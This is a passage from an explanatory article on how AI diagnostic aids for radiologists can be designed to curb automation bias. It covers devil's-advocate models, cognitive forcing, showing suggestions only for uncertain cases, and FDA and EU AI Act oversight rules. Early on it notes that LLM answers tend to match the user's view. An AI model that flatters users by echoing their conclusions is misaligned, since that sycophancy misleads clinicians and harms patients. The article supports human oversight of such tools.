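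An LLM could go further and act as a devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the radiologist concluded. The comparison by Everett and colleagues came closest, because the model criticized the doctor's diagnoses, but it also criticized its own and looked for agreement. No published experiment appears to have tested a true devil's advocate on radiologists.

A devil's advocate program would need firm instructions to disagree, since LLM answers tend to match the user's view. It would also have to produce arguments against every diagnosis, including the right ones. In the chest imaging study by Song and colleagues, readers were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it came with a better rationale. If the program's arguments were persuasive, it could do most of its harm in routine work, where radiologists are nearly always right.

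A safer version might name a feature that would distinguish the two diseases instead of arguing for one of them. For a radiologist who has diagnosed a glioma, it could display "Abscess: does the center show restricted diffusion?" The radiologist can check this on the scan, and the answer may count for or against the suggestion. The record system that Kostopoulou and colleagues tested in 2017 offered something similar. Doctors could click on a disease to see its typical symptoms and signs and mark them as present or absent, which reordered the list of diseases. The researchers tested the system only as a whole, so it is unknown how much this function contributed.

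### Making people think before they see the answer

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that users have to think before they can rely on it. Le and colleagues list four versions. The system can require users to make their own decision first, make them wait 30 seconds for the AI's answer, show the answer only when they ask for it, or give an explanation without the answer.

The best-known test of cognitive forcing is by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who gave an everyday task to members of the general public. According to Miller, cognitive forcing made participants rely slightly less on the AI, especially when it was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their performance. Participants also liked these designs least, which Buçinca and colleagues attribute to reluctance to make a mental effort.

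People may not anticipate this reluctance. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 whether they would rather have an adviser who tells them the answer or one who only comments on their own ideas, just three chose the first. But among the veterinary radiologists, who had used a system, those who had to answer first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its results immediately. The group that answered first also rated it much lower for speed, although both groups took about three minutes per image.

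The time lost to a compulsory delay is easier to predict. The early list for family doctors stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. A radiologist who had to wait that long for each of 100 examinations in a day would spend 33 minutes waiting. Showing suggestions only on request takes almost no extra time, but the people who need help may not ask for it. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a hospital trial in which junior doctors consulted a diagnostic program only about 2% of the time.

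### When to show nothing

A system could show suggestions only for difficult cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 routine studies, radiologists who saw a list corrected 12 errors and made 19 new ones. Suppose the system instead shows the list for only 100 studies, which include half of the radiologists' 40 errors. If they respond to the list at the same rates as before, they correct 6 errors and make about 2 new ones. That is a net gain of about 4 right diagnoses, compared with a net loss of 7 in the earlier example.

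Finding those 100 studies is the hard part, and the system's uncertainty may be a better guide to them than the reader's. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on mammography software that marks each result as reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain. When a result is uncertain, the software prompts radiologists to rely on their own assessment. Radiologists detected 95% of cancers with this software, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI.

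That is a large improvement, but the cases were very different from those in ordinary screening. Only 66.4% of the women whom unaided radiologists cleared were actually free of cancer, whereas in a screening program nearly all of them would be. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, wants larger reader studies and tests on more varied groups of women.

Another option is to show a suggestion only when the system disagrees with the reader. This avoids the risk that Kourtidis and colleagues raised, that doctors who see their own diagnosis on a list will take it as confirmation. However, most disagreements could be false alarms. Suppose a radiologist misdiagnoses 40 of 1,000 patients, the system misdiagnoses 200, and their errors are unrelated. The system would then be right about 32 of the radiologist's 40 errors, but it would also disagree with 192 correct diagnoses, or six false alarms for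 every useful alert. If the system misdiagnosed only 50 patients, there would be 38 useful alerts and 48 false ones, which a radiologist might tolerate.

If the system shows an alternative only when its diagnosis differs from the radiologist's, a radiologist who knows this will take the absence of an alternative as confirmation. They may then check less carefully, as people do with unmarked parts of an image.

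The best number of suggestions has not been established. The 17 diseases that helped family doctors would be a lot to read for every scan. A conformal list may be shorter, but it still includes diagnoses the reader has already considered. Once a radiologist has recorded a diagnosis, it would probably be enough to suggest one or two plausible diseases missing from the draft, each with a feature to check.

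### What US and European rules require

US law exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions from regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyze medical images. It must work from ordinary medical information and let the professional review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software. A model that suggests diagnoses from a scan is therefore a regulated device, however it presents them. A program like BRAINSTORM, which works from written findings, might qualify for the exemption.

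The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. In the 2022 version, the agency preferred lists of options to single answers, reasoning that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering alternatives. It relaxed this position in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

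The preference for lists sounds sensible, but the limited evidence from radiologists, in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doesn't support it.

The European Union's AI Act deals with automation bias more directly. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Users must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override it. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because EU law requires an independent body to assess it as a medical device. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would begin for medical devices on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

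Article 14 leaves the timing, number and form of suggestions to developers. Changing what radiologists see and when they see it may be a better way to meet the requirement on automation bias than relying mainly on warnings and training. In the trial that Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions misled physicians even though they had been trained.
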